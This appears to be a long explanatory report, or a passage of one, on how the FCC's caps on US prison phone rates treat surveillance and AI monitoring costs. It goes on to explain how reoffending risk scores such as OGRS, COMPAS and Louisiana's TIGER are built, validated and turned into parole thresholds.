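The Martha Wright-Reed Act, which became law in January 2023, requires "just and reasonable" rates for callers and fair compensation for suppliers. It also requires the FCC to consider the cost of safety and security measures "necessary to provide" the service. Much of the dispute since then has been about which measures are necessary. Blocking calls to a victim's number is arguably part of running a prison phone service, while transcribing calls for a detective looks more like a service to the police.

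In July 2024 the FCC unanimously adopted much lower caps and banned site commissions. It had sorted the companies' security costs into seven categories and decided that only two were "used and useful" in providing calls. The five it rejected included recording, monitoring and voice biometrics. The FCC picks each cap from a range between a low and a high estimate of costs, and it left the five categories out of the low estimate only. The order therefore limited how much monitoring could add to a family's bill, but Wiener slightly overstated its effect by describing it as a ban on charging people for their own surveillance.

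Securus and Pay Tel, a smaller supplier, asked a federal appeals court to suspend the caps. The court refused in November 2024, according to Prison Phone Justice's *First Circuit Rejects Request by Securus and Pay Tel*. But on 30 June 2025 the FCC postponed the deadlines to April 2027, partly to "ensure sufficient funding for safety and security tools". On 28 October its commissioners voted two to one for higher caps.

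The table combines figures from Prison Policy Initiative's *FCC postpones its groundbreaking 2024 rules* (2025) and *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* (2025). The 2025 caps include the two-cent fee.

| People held | Cap before 2024 order | 2024 cap | 2025 cap | 15 minutes at the 2025 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons, any number | $0.14 | $0.06 | $0.11 | $1.65 |
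| Jails, 1,000 or more | $0.16 | $0.06 | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Jails, 350–999 | $0.21 | $0.07 | $0.12 | $1.80 |
| Jails, 100–349 | $0.21 | $0.09 | $0.13 | $1.95 |
| Jails, 50–99 | $0.21 | $0.12 | $0.15 | $2.25 |
| Jails, under 50 | $0.21 | $0.12 | $0.19 | $2.85 |

The earliest caps did not cover calls within a state. The FCC found that a 15-minute call from a smaller jail could cost as much as $12.10, according to the Benton Institute's *Furious at the FCC, Arkansas jail cancels inmate phone calls* (2025). So even the 2025 caps are a large improvement for some families.

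The 2025 order counts all seven categories of security spending, which added $346 million to the FCC's low estimate. The agency said its data were too poor to separate one kind of cost from another, because companies had sorted their spending inconsistently. Some had used "monitoring" to cover both help for investigators and software that blocks calls to certain numbers, so leaving out that category also left out some of the cost of providing calls.

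Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She agreed that jails need security but argued that law enforcement should pay for work unrelated to connecting calls. Her examples, taken from the companies' own reports, included processing search warrants and supplying "skilled investigators". She also pointed out that the companies had failed to provide good data and then benefited from that failure. Her objection is strong because the FCC could have demanded better figures before it raised the caps. Instead, callers pay for all the costs the companies reported until someone shows that some should be excluded.

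The two-cent fee is meant to cover an institution's costs of giving people access to phones. The cost estimate is based partly on a 2015 survey by the National Sheriffs' Association. Worth Rises, a group that campaigns against companies profiting from prisons, told the FCC that such a fee was "duplicative at best" and at worst a way around the ban on commissions. The FCC replied that the fee is capped and limited to real costs, and it kept the ban. Suppliers had to comply with the new rules by 6 April 2026.

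Broadband Breakfast's *Securus, Pay Tel Looking to Drop Legal Challenge to Prison Phone Rates* (2026) reports that Securus and Pay Tel, satisfied with the higher caps, moved in February to end their case against the 2024 order. Others challenged the 2025 order in five appeals courts, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2025), and those cases are now pending before the First Circuit, which had refused to suspend the 2024 caps. One challenger, the Rhode Island community group DARE, argues that the order makes callers pay for security that is not used and useful in providing calls.

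In October 2026 the First Circuit upheld most of the 2024 order, including the ban on commissions. It left the question of security costs for the 2025 case. UCC Media Justice, a church ministry opposing the higher rates, expects oral argument in that case in 2027. The 2025 caps apply in the meantime. According to Law360's *Ga. Sheriff Says Call Rate Cap Waiver Needed For Rural Jails*, one of the largest suppliers has asked permission to exceed even those caps, and a Georgia sheriff supports the request.

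### Baxter County

Sheriffs argue that phone revenue pays for monitoring and that a jail can't safely allow calls it can't monitor, so they may have to remove the phones if they lose the revenue. John Montgomery, the sheriff of Baxter County, Arkansas, shut off his jail's phones on 30 March 2025, two days before the 2024 caps reached smaller jails. In KTLO's *Sheriff Montgomery says change to inmate phone system was business decision* (2025), he explains the shutdown as a choice about how to spend local tax dollars. He also says that monitored calls had helped solve and prevent many crimes, and that he wishes people cared as much about victims as about criminals.

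The jail holds roughly 80 to 130 people a night and does not allow visitors under seven. *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners* (Quandt, 2026) reports that Ian Tice, who spent three months there awaiting trial from December 2025, had no contact in that time with his two younger children, aged three and five. Whenever the phone rang, the three-year-old asked whether it was his father.

Baxter County shows that a sheriff may actually cut off the phones, but it is much weaker evidence that the caps made phone service unaffordable. The jail had been receiving a commission from Securus, according to Prison Phone Justice's *FCC Releases Final Version of Order Gutting 2024 Phone Cap Regulations*, so the sheriff stood to lose income as well as monitoring. The phones were still off when Quandt wrote in October 2026, although the FCC had suspended the 2024 caps three months after the shut-off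 and later raised them. Perhaps the ban on commissions matters more to the sheriff than the caps do, or the jail has got used to running without phones.

Pay Tel told the FCC that it had stopped serving four small jails in Arizona and New Mexico, which went back to supervised pay phones. Securus said it had left three smaller facilities but did not name them. The Prison Policy Initiative says that a lawyer who looked into Pay Tel's claims about New Mexico found the evidence for them weak.

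Small jails cost more per minute to serve because they spread fixed costs over fewer calls. But jails with fewer than 50 people held only about 19,100 people in the year to June 2022, and their costs are a poor reason to raise the cap for prisons, which hold more than a million. According to a Worth Rises count that Gomez cited, 76 percent of prison systems already charged no more than the 2024 caps. She suggested that the FCC could have considered exemptions for individual jails that proved they needed them. That would have helped those jails without raising the cap everywhere else.

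### What the supplier gets from the recordings

The supplier also gets a recording of every monitored call and may be able to use it to build new products. Securus's model trained on Texas prison calls is the clearest example. Few companies outside the industry could assemble such a collection of recordings. These are private conversations among people who had hardly any other way to talk, and Securus collected them while selling the calls.

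Prison Phone Justice points out that people who stay on the line after the recorded warning probably don't know the recording could help train an AI model. The Texas recordings span seven years, so some must date from before Securus began building its AI tools in 2023, and the people on those calls could hardly have been told about this use.

Bianca Tylek, the executive director of Worth Rises, objects to the price as well as the lack of consent. She says Securus is not paying people for their data but "actually charging them while collecting their data". The 2025 rules may make this worse, because the FCC acknowledges that the security costs companies report can include research and platform development. Callers may therefore be helping to pay to develop software that learned from their own conversations. No published figure shows how much of the rate, if any, goes to AI.

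Suppliers respond that monitoring is part of a safe phone service and that callers benefit from it too. In its 2025 brief to the First Circuit, Securus supports the aim of cheaper calls but says the law also provides for funding necessary security and paying suppliers fairly. Securus and Pay Tel have told the FCC that voice biometrics protects people in custody from account theft. Securus also told MIT Technology Review that its AI looks for broad patterns rather than targeting individuals, and that it helps understaffed prisons.

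The point about theft is sound, since a person whose PIN is stolen can lose both money and calls. But these arguments support monitoring calls, which a supplier can do without keeping the recordings to build products. A better argument for letting suppliers use recordings this way would be that income from new products could make calls cheaper. That might happen if suppliers competed for callers, but they compete for contracts with institutions.

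### Why monitoring grows whether or not it works

A sheriff who gets monitoring software at no cost to the jail has little reason to ask how many assaults it prevents, because it only has to be useful now and then to be worth keeping. Suppliers told the FCC that when the 2024 order threatened this arrangement, many facilities gave up some of their security tools because they couldn't afford them. The suppliers called this a danger to the public, and it may have been one in some places, since a poor county may be unable to afford a valuable tool. But facilities would also have given up the tools if sheriffs had never thought they were worth the full price. Gomez noted that the FCC's order cites no incident in which the lower caps made a facility unsafe.

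Suppliers have reasons to add monitoring that don't depend on whether it flags calls correctly. They can no longer offer commissions on calls, so extra features are one of the main ways left to win a contract. More recordings also give them more training data. Spending on monitoring may support higher price caps later, because the FCC currently treats all reported security costs as legitimate. Securus and ViaPath dominate the market, so their spending has a large effect on the industry average. Between reviews, however, a cap gives suppliers a reason to spend less, because they keep whatever they don't spend.

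Payment by the minute gives suppliers and families one shared interest, more frequent calls. High rates discourage calls and may also harm security. The Equal Justice Initiative's *FCC Delays Rate Reductions for Calls with People in Prison* quotes a statement that lower rates have helped curb illicit cell phones. If that is right, charging callers for monitoring pushes some of them towards unmonitored phones.

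### What a contract could require

The most useful change would be for institutions to pay for monitoring from their own budgets, at a price listed separately from the phone service. A prison director would then have to decide whether voice matching was worth more than another officer. Public funding is possible, since six states already pay for prison calls out of taxes, according to Criminal Legal News' *FCC head changes his mind making inmates calls pricier*. More counties might stop providing phones, as Baxter County did, so a state that made jails pay for monitoring should also require them to provide phones.

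Contracts could also require published accuracy tests. Staff would listen to a random sample of flagged calls and report how many flags were correct, with separate figures for each language. They would also need to check some unflagged calls to learn what the software had missed. An error rate doesn't reveal which words the software looks for, which should answer a supplier who objects that publishing results would help people evade the system. Part of the fee could depend on the results, but never on the number of flags, because that would pay the supplier for false alarms.

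A deletion date would limit how many recordings a supplier could accumulate. Wiener suggests that prison authorities should have access to communications for perhaps three to six months, and that nobody else should have access. He would also ban AI scanning of calls. A fixed deletion date would need exceptions for open investigations and for the defence, since a recording can clear someone as well as convict them. Deleting recordings would also do little about a model already trained on them, so the contract should settle, before the first call, whether the supplier may use them for training. An institution that allows training could demand cheaper calls in return.

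## How reoffending risk scores are built and how accurate they are

A reoffending risk score uses a person's record to estimate how likely they are to commit another offence within a set period, usually one or two years. Prison and probation staff use these scores to decide how closely to supervise someone, which treatment programmes to offer and what to tell a court before sentencing.

England and Wales are a useful example because the government has published a scoring formula in full and checked its predictions against whether tens of thousands of people reoffended. Its Offender Assessment System, OASys, dates from 2001. Prison and probation officers use it to record each person's history, problems and needs, and the software calculates several scores from their entries. The calculations are simple by the standards of 2026, and many people wouldn't call them AI. But newer methods predicted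 only slightly better when the government tried them on the same kind of data.

### What goes into a score

The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) is the simplest of the scores. *OGRS 3* (Francis, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009) describes its third version as based only on age, gender and criminal history. An officer enters the person's age, sex, current offence, age at first sanction and number of previous sanctions. A sanction is a conviction or a caution, which is a formal police warning. No interview is needed, so the service can score everyone.

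Other predictors, such as OGP for general reoffending and OVP for violence, combine the criminal record with an officer's ratings of the person's life. In a full OASys assessment, the officer rates problems with housing, work, drugs, alcohol, relationships, temper and attitudes to crime, and the predictors use some of these ratings. The ratings can change during a sentence, so a person who finds a home or stops using drugs can in principle lower the score. They also depend on the officer's judgement, and a false entry in the file can raise the score.

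*Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation by Ministry of Justice analysts, found that only 55 percent of people starting supervision in the second half of 2018 had the full assessment. The violence predictor then in use could not score the rest.

To build a predictor, analysts take a group of people from past years, note what was on record about each of them at the start, and look up who later reoffended. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* quotes a podcast in which Philip Howard, the ministry's head of risk assessment data science, described this process. The ministry's analysts link prison and probation records to the Police National Computer, the national database of convictions and cautions, and use that database again to see who reoffended. A statistical program then finds the weights that best fit the results. The weights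 in OGRS3 come from people who entered the dataset in the first three months of 2002.

### One score worked by hand

OGRS and most of the other OASys predictors use logistic regression. The program adds up the weights that apply to a person to get a total, z, and converts it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and −2 gives 12 percent. The conversion keeps every result between 0 and 100 percent, however long the person's record is.

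*A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)* (Moore, 2015) includes a chapter by Howard with the weights for OGRS4/G, a newer version of OGRS3. Probation officers were still using OGRS3 in 2024 because the service had lacked the resources to install OGRS4/G. The government uses OGRS4/G, though, to adjust its national reoffending figures for changes in who is in the system, according to the ministry's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026).

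Take a man of 18 whom a court has just sentenced for a public order offence. He got his first sanction at 13 and has had eight before this one, so he now has nine. For a man aged 18 or over with at least three sanctions, on the day of sentence or release, the total is:

z = 7.98337 + age terms + offence weight − 0.0082958 × sanctions + 1.03816 × pace

age terms = −0.53236 × age + 0.016939 × age² − 0.000238996 × age³ + 0.000001194 × age⁴

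pace = ln(sanctions / (age + 26 − age at first sanction))

The pace term measures how quickly the sanctions have accumulated. For this man it is the natural logarithm of 9/31, or −1.24. The table shows how his total is calculated, along with the total for a man of 39 with the same offence, number of sanctions and age at first sanction.

| Part of the total | Aged 18 | Aged 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 7.98 | 7.98 |
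| Age terms | −5.36 | −6.41 |
| Public order offence | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Nine sanctions | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Pace, multiplied by its weight | −1.28 | −1.82 |
| Total (z) | 1.35 | −0.24 |
| Chance of a proven reoffence within two years | 79% | 44% |

Howard's chapter gives 80 and 45 percent for the same two cases. The small difference may arise because the chapter's text describes the weight for the number of sanctions as positive, but its table lists it as negative.

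Age affects the score in two ways. Older men generally reoffend less, and nine sanctions spread over 26 years suggest a slower pace of offending than nine in five years. The difference is even larger in OGRS3, which gives scores of 78 percent at 18 and 39 percent at 39.

Changing the 18-year-old's other details one at a time shows how much each affects his score. If his current offence were fraud, his score would be about 73 percent. If he had two earlier sanctions instead of eight, it would be 56 percent. An 18-year-old woman with the same record would score about 65 percent.

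An advantage of a simple published formula is that anyone with the five facts and a calculator can check the result. A defence lawyer who finds that an officer counted a sanction twice can show exactly how the mistake affected the score, whereas nobody outside Securus can do this for a flag from its language model.

### Calibration and ranking

A risk score of 79 percent is well calibrated if about 79 of every 100 people with that score reoffend. The score can only be tested on a group, because one person will either reoffend or not, and neither outcome makes the score right or wrong.

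Calibrated scores can still fail to distinguish people who will reoffend from people who won't. If 45 percent of people reoffend and everyone gets a score of 45 percent, the scores match the overall rate but are useless for telling people apart. The usual test of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counted as half. In this example it would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A high AUC doesn't guarantee calibration either. If a programmer halved everybody's score by mistake, the AUC wouldn't change, but every prediction would be far too low.

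Moore's compendium tested the first versions of OGP and OVP. Both predicted more reoffending than the analysts observed, and both were less accurate at ranking Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity people by risk than at ranking White people. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the people studied were sentenced well over fifteen years ago.

In the more recent test, Craik and colleagues studied 81,258 people who started supervision in the community between July and December 2018, either after leaving prison or on a community or suspended sentence. They followed them for two years and allowed about two more for cases to reach court. They measured ranking with the C-index, which is interpreted like an AUC but can include people they couldn't follow for the whole period.

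| Predictor and people tested | Outcome | Observed rate | Predicted minus observed | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3, everyone | Any proven reoffence | 45.1% | +3.8 points | 0.736 |
| OGRS3, people with a full OASys assessment | Any proven reoffence | 56.0% | +1.1 points | 0.711 |
| OGP2, people with a full OASys assessment | Any proven reoffence | 56.0% | −1.5 points | 0.717 |
| RSR, everyone | Serious violent or sexual reoffence | 2.1% | −0.4 points | 0.752 |
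| OSP/C, men with a history of sexual offending | Contact sexual reoffence | 2.2% | −1.1 points | 0.676 |

OGP2 was not in use at the time of the study. The Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR) score adds together predictions for serious violence, contact sexual offences and indecent images of children. OSP/C is the prediction for contact sexual offences.

OGRS3's C-index of 0.736 means that in about 74 of every 100 pairs made up of someone who reoffended and someone who didn't, it gave the higher score to the person who reoffended. That is useful but far from decisive. Some pairs are easy to rank, such as a 60-year-old first offender and a 20-year-old with a dozen convictions. Two young men with similar records are much harder to rank, and they are more like the cases officials find difficult.

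The officers' answers about housing, drugs and attitudes improved the predictions only slightly. Among people with a full assessment, OGP2 had a C-index of 0.717 and OGRS3, which used no interview, had 0.711. (The study labels the first "good" and the second "acceptable" because its cutoff falls between them.) For serious violence, the answers raised the C-index from 0.737 to 0.751. A full assessment may still be worth doing because it can show that someone needs housing, but it is a lot of work if the only aim is a better prediction.

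Craik and colleagues call OGRS3 well calibrated by a loose standard, which accepts any predictor whose odds are within about 25 percent of the observed odds. OGRS3's predictions were 6 points too high in the high-risk band. The error was much larger for people who had already spent time under supervision without reoffending, which OGRS3 does not take into account. In a snapshot of everyone on probation in June 2018, it overestimated reoffending in the high-risk band by 17 points. A score calculated on the day of release is therefore a poor guide to the same person's risk a year later.

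The sexual offence predictors also did badly. OSP/C predicted about half the contact sexual reoffending that occurred, and its C-index was well below the 0.763 in earlier research. Its results for particular groups are almost meaningless because the numbers are small. Among men aged 18 to 20, it ranked people worse than guessing would, but only ten of the 190 reoffended. The ministry has since revised these predictors, which suggests that regular testing is worthwhile.

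OGRS3 ranked Black people and people of mixed ethnicity less accurately than White and Asian people. OSP/C and RSR predicted too little reoffending by Black people, whereas the usual worry about bias is that scores predict too much. OSP/C was 2.7 points too low for Black men with a history of sexual offending, although the study included only 374 of them. RSR, which covers everyone, predicted serious reoffending for about 1.7 percent of Black people, while 3.1 percent had a proven serious reoffence. For people of mixed ethnicity, the figures were 2.1 and 3.8 percent. Conviction data can't show whether the scores missed a real difference in violence or police and courts were quicker to convict people in these groups.

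### Whether ARNS has replaced OASys

The Ministry of Justice plans to replace OASys with a service called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths, or ARNS. *Administration of Justice* (Richards, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, said that a small group of staff in four probation regions was testing ARNS and that parts of it would roll out nationally from March 2026. The sentence-planning part went live nationally in April, but in August 2026 a Ministry of Justice contract notice, *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project* (2026), still described the replacement of OASys as yet to come.

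### An attempt to predict serious violence

In 2021 the prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether sharing more police data would help probation staff identify people who might kill or seriously injure someone. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) reports what the ministry's researchers found. The Guardian had already covered the project in April 2025, under a headline about a tool to identify the "people most likely to kill".

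The researchers studied 274,811 people with at least one conviction and one full OASys assessment before January 2015. They gathered more than 1,500 variables about them from probation, prison and police records, then checked who was convicted of serious non-sexual violence in the next nine years. About 4.5 percent of the men and 1.9 percent of the women were.

Researchers compared logistic regression with two machine learning methods and preferred one called an Explainable Boosting Machine. It draws a separate curve for the effect of each variable and adds up the results, so staff can see what raised a person's risk score. Using 40 variables, it scored 0.139 for men on a measure that summarises precision across all thresholds, only slightly above the 0.137 for ordinary logistic regression. Guessing would score 0.045. All the new models did better than the ministry's existing predictor.

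The study reports that, in a test on new data, the preferred model was 93.5 percent accurate at predicting whether men would commit serious violence. This figure means little because serious violence is so rare that predicting no man would commit it would be correct about 95.5 percent of the time.

Precision, the share of flagged people who are later convicted of serious violence, is a more informative measure. When the researchers used a threshold similar to the one in the current tool, 18 percent of the men flagged in the test were later convicted of serious violence. The published figures also imply that, out of 1,000 men, the model would flag about 40, of whom seven or eight would be convicted, and miss about 35 others who would be. For women, the text of the study gives a precision of about one in 15, but the test data give one in 22. Setchi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can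 predict such an offence with much certainty.

Information from local police forces did not improve the existing model. The researchers had obtained records from Greater Manchester and the West Midlands that included dropped charges and incidents that never led to a charge. This was a fairly weak test, because the records covered only about 8 percent of the people in the study. Still, it gives the ministry no evidence to justify using allegations that nobody proved, which is about the most objectionable kind of data it could add. Violence in custody was a much better predictor. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. (Scores that predict violence inside prison are a separate matter.)

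The fairness test is harder to judge. The researchers did not use ethnicity to make predictions, and they found no variable that closely tracked it. False-positive rates were similar across five ethnic groups, but only after the researchers adjusted for differences in how common serious violence was and in characteristics such as age. The report doesn't give the unadjusted rates. A person who was wrongly flagged would probably want to know those too, since the adjustment may remove much of the difference that people object to.

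The ministry described the project as research only and did not use the study to decide anything about anyone's supervision. But Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison incidents to future predictors and considering Explainable Boosting Machines for the next generation. So although the ministry had not built a tool for use, its critics were right that the work could lead to one.

### Offences that never reach the record

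Every figure so far concerns proven reoffending, which means a conviction or caution. The *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* says that official records underestimate the true amount. Police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences in 2025, while a national survey of victims estimated 9.6 million crimes. The two figures don't cover exactly the same offences, and only some recorded offences lead to a conviction. Many American tools measure reoffending by rearrest, which picks up more of the missing offences but also counts people who committed no new offence.

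Risk scores are too low because police don't catch everyone who reoffends, and they rank people unfairly because police catch a larger share of some people's offences than of others'. Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police catch 60 percent of those reoffenders in one and 40 percent in the other. The proven reoffending rates will be 30 and 20 percent, so a perfectly calibrated score will rate people in the first neighbourhood as one and a half times as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A validation study won't detect this error, because it checks the scores against the same convictions.

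Uneven policing can also affect the scores through the data used to calculate them. In the worked example, six extra sanctions raised an 18-year-old's score from 56 to 79 percent, and a teenager whom the police watch closely will collect sanctions faster. Statewatch cites two legal scholars, Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike, who warn that racially biased policing can skew the OASys data in this way and bias its predictions.

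Uneven detection by police can distort predictions for some offences more than others. Police find out about nearly every killing, so predictions of homicide are less open to this distortion than predictions of drug possession. That is a reason to predict serious violence separately, even though its rarity makes the predictions less precise.

### People who were never released

Developers also have to build a score from data on people who had the chance to reoffend in the community. If a parole board keeps someone in prison, nobody finds out what that person would have done outside.

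Training a model only on people the board released can skew its scores, because the board tries to pick people who won't reoffend rather than choosing at random. For example, a board might refuse most young men with gang ties and release only the few who have a job waiting and a brother willing to take them in. Suppose few of these men reoffend. If the data include the gang ties but not the job or the brother, a model trained on them will score gang ties as fairly low risk. It will then underestimate the risk of the men the board refused, and nobody will notice unless the board starts releasing them.

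In England and Wales, most people leave prison automatically at a point set by law, so the problem is smaller than in many US parole systems. Some people still return to custody before they have had two full years in which to reoffend. According to the study's technical appendix, the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024), this cut short the follow-up for serious reoffending for about 20 percent of people, and for 38 percent of those whom a screening test identified as likely to have learning disabilities or similar difficulties. The C-index uses what is known about these people up to their return to custody. But if officers recalled the people they were most worried about, those who stayed in the community may be a poor guide to what the recalled people would have done.

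Setchi and colleagues excluded anyone who spent at least 90 percent of the nine years in custody, to reduce bias. Treating these people as free to reoffend would have been misleading, but they probably included some of the most dangerous people in the original population. The researchers also note that the riskiest people get more supervision. If an officer prevents an attack, the prediction counts as a false positive even though it was useful.

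One partial solution is to compare decision makers who differ in strictness. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where a defendant's judge depended largely on who was working that day. Lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and those cases gave some evidence about how such people behave when free. The method gives no evidence about defendants whom every judge would have detained.

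### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about fairness in risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in the United States that rates people from 1 to 10. Setchi and colleagues note that it is one of the few such tools to consider a person's neighbourhood and parents' criminal history.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among people with no new arrest in two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high rating to 45 percent of the Black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones. The tool's developer, then called Northpointe, replied that the same rating meant about the same thing for both groups, since Black and white people rated high-risk were rearrested at similar rates.

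Both sides' calculations were roughly correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, and a separate team led by Kleinberg soon showed that the two kinds of fairness generally conflict when one group reoffends at a higher rate. The table shows why, using two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60 percent of people rated high-risk reoffend and 20 percent of those rated low-risk do, so the score is perfectly calibrated for each.

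| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk | 750 | 250 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| Rated high-risk and don't reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| All who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = 14% |

More people in group A reoffend, so a calibrated score has to rate more of them high-risk. Some of those people won't reoffend, and they make up a larger share of a smaller number of harmless people. Chouldechova's formula expresses the general relation, with p as the base rate:

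false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (share of reoffenders rated high-risk)

If a risk score has the same precision in two groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders in each, the group with the higher base rate of reoffending must have a higher false-positive rate, unless the predictions are perfect.

An agency could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a higher threshold for group A. But it would be treating two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group, which would often be unlawful if the groups were racial. It would also miss more reoffenders in group A, whose victims may well belong to group A too. These are good reasons to prefer calibration, but they assume that the base rates measure how often people actually reoffend. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same behaviour, calibration preserves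 the difference in arrests and makes it look like a difference in behaviour.

The size of the conflict also varies from place to place. In the English data, the proven reoffending rate was 47.7 percent for White people and 47.6 percent for Black people, so there is almost no conflict between those two groups for general reoffending. For serious reoffending, the rates were 2.1 and 3.1 percent, so there is a conflict. An agency should check its own figures before deciding that the Florida dispute applies to it.

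### Whether people predict any better

The best argument for risk scores is that somebody has to predict who will reoffend anyway, and people do it badly. A parole board without a score still makes a guess, but doesn't record it as a number that anyone can check.

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in medicine, psychology and related fields. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies. Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries suggesting that structured tools also predict violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. Formulas also have the advantage of producing the same result whenever the inputs are the same.

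Risk scores can be no more accurate than predictions by people without relevant training. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave untrained people recruited online short descriptions of Broward County defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. Their pooled answers were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the COMPAS risk score. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as either.

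*The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, 2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and found that its design had helped the human participants, who saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each guess whether it was right. Without that feedback, or with more information to sort through, people did worse than the algorithms. Those conditions are closer to the ones real officials face, since they have thick files and seldom hear how their cases turned out. Dressel and Farid's finding about the two-variable formula still stands, and it fits the English results, in which long assessments and newer methods predicted little better than age and criminal record alone.

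A good score can nevertheless separate groups with very different risks. When Howard tested OGRS4/G on about 604,000 people, 4 percent of those in the lowest-scoring tenth reoffended within two years, compared with 66 percent in the highest-scoring tenth. A probation service with too few officers should consider a difference that large when it decides whom to see every week. But a third of the people in the highest tenth had no proven reoffence. Refusing such a person parole can keep them in prison unnecessarily for years, a far greater harm than the few hours lost to an unnecessary weekly appointment. Louisiana's parole law now allows a risk score to rule people out.

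## How a risk score decides parole or detention

Software produces a risk score, which is either a probability or a number of points. Somebody chooses thresholds that sort the scores into bands, such as low, moderate and high, and a law or policy sets out what should happen to people in each band. The official deciding on parole or detention then accepts or overrides the recommendation. Validation studies test the score itself, but an accurate score can still lead to bad decisions if the thresholds or the policy are wrong.

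### The value judgement in a threshold

Suppose a parole board holds everyone whose chance of reoffending is above a threshold and releases everyone else. It can hold someone who would not have reoffended, a mistake with cost C_FP, or release someone who does reoffend, a mistake with cost C_FN. For a person whose chance of reoffending is p, holding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and releasing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Holding is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which is when:

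p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful release is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful detention, the risk threshold for holding someone is 1/2.5, or 40 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. A board that holds ten people, each with a 10 percent risk, would expect to prevent one from reoffending and to hold nine unnecessarily. That is worthwhile only if releasing the one would do at least as much harm as detaining the nine.

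| Threshold for holding someone | A wrongful release, compared with a wrongful detention |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times as bad |
| 20% | 4 times as bad |
| 40% | 1.5 times as bad |
| 50% | Equally bad |
| 60% | Two-thirds as bad |

Every threshold implies a ratio like this, even if nobody thought about it. The English formula gave a man of 18 a 79 percent chance of reoffending and a man of 39 with a similar record a 44 percent chance. A 40 percent threshold would hold both men and a 50 percent threshold would hold only the younger one, and better statistics can't settle which threshold is right.

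The right ratio also depends on the offence. Most people would accept nine unnecessary detentions to prevent a murder, at least if the detentions were short, but hardly anyone would accept nine to prevent one act of shoplifting. If a score predicts any return to prison, a single threshold applies the same ratio to both. The formula also leaves out the harm and expense of detaining people who would have reoffended, although their families lose them too and the state pays for their cells. Including these would raise the threshold.

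### TIGER before 2024

Louisiana's score is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it about a decade ago with a $1.75 million federal grant. ProPublica and Verite News investigated the tool in 2025. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that the plan was to find the people most likely to return to prison and flood them with services such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

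The state started using the scores in parole decisions in 2018, which was fairly close to the original plan. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), a promotional article, presents TIGER as the replacement for a 13-question tool that the parole board already used. Nordyke himself had used a favourable TIGER score in 2016 to help win parole for Andrew Hundley, who was sentenced to life at 15.

TIGER's developers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. LSU puts the tool's accuracy at 80 percent or more, compared with 62 percent for the old tool. About 42 percent of people released in the state were returning to prison within five years, so a forecast that nobody would return would have been right about 58 percent of the time. If the accuracy figures cover the same period, the old tool was barely more accurate than that forecast, while TIGER was much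 more accurate.

According to ProPublica, the factors in the score include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana-related convictions and earlier parole revocations. Most of these can't change, and none reflects what the person has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. The parole board used to be able to make up for that. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, said he wouldn't reject someone for a moderate rating and cared more about what the person had accomplished. Some other members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating.

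### The law that made the score a bar

In March 2024 Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, signed a parole bill that covered people already in prison. The state senate had passed it by 28 votes to 11, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2024). A companion law abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August 2024.

Under the old law, a low rating was one of several conditions for parole by a majority vote, and a panel could still release a person with a higher rating if every member agreed. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) requires both a low rating and a unanimous vote. It also requires three years without a major disciplinary offence, up from one. The board can still refuse parole to a person with a low rating, but it can no longer release anyone with a higher one.

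The law requires a "validated" instrument approved by the head of the corrections department, but it doesn't name TIGER or define "low risk" as a probability. The legislature thus left officials to make the value judgement about how much risk counts as low. They could make thousands of people eligible or ineligible by moving the boundary between low and moderate.

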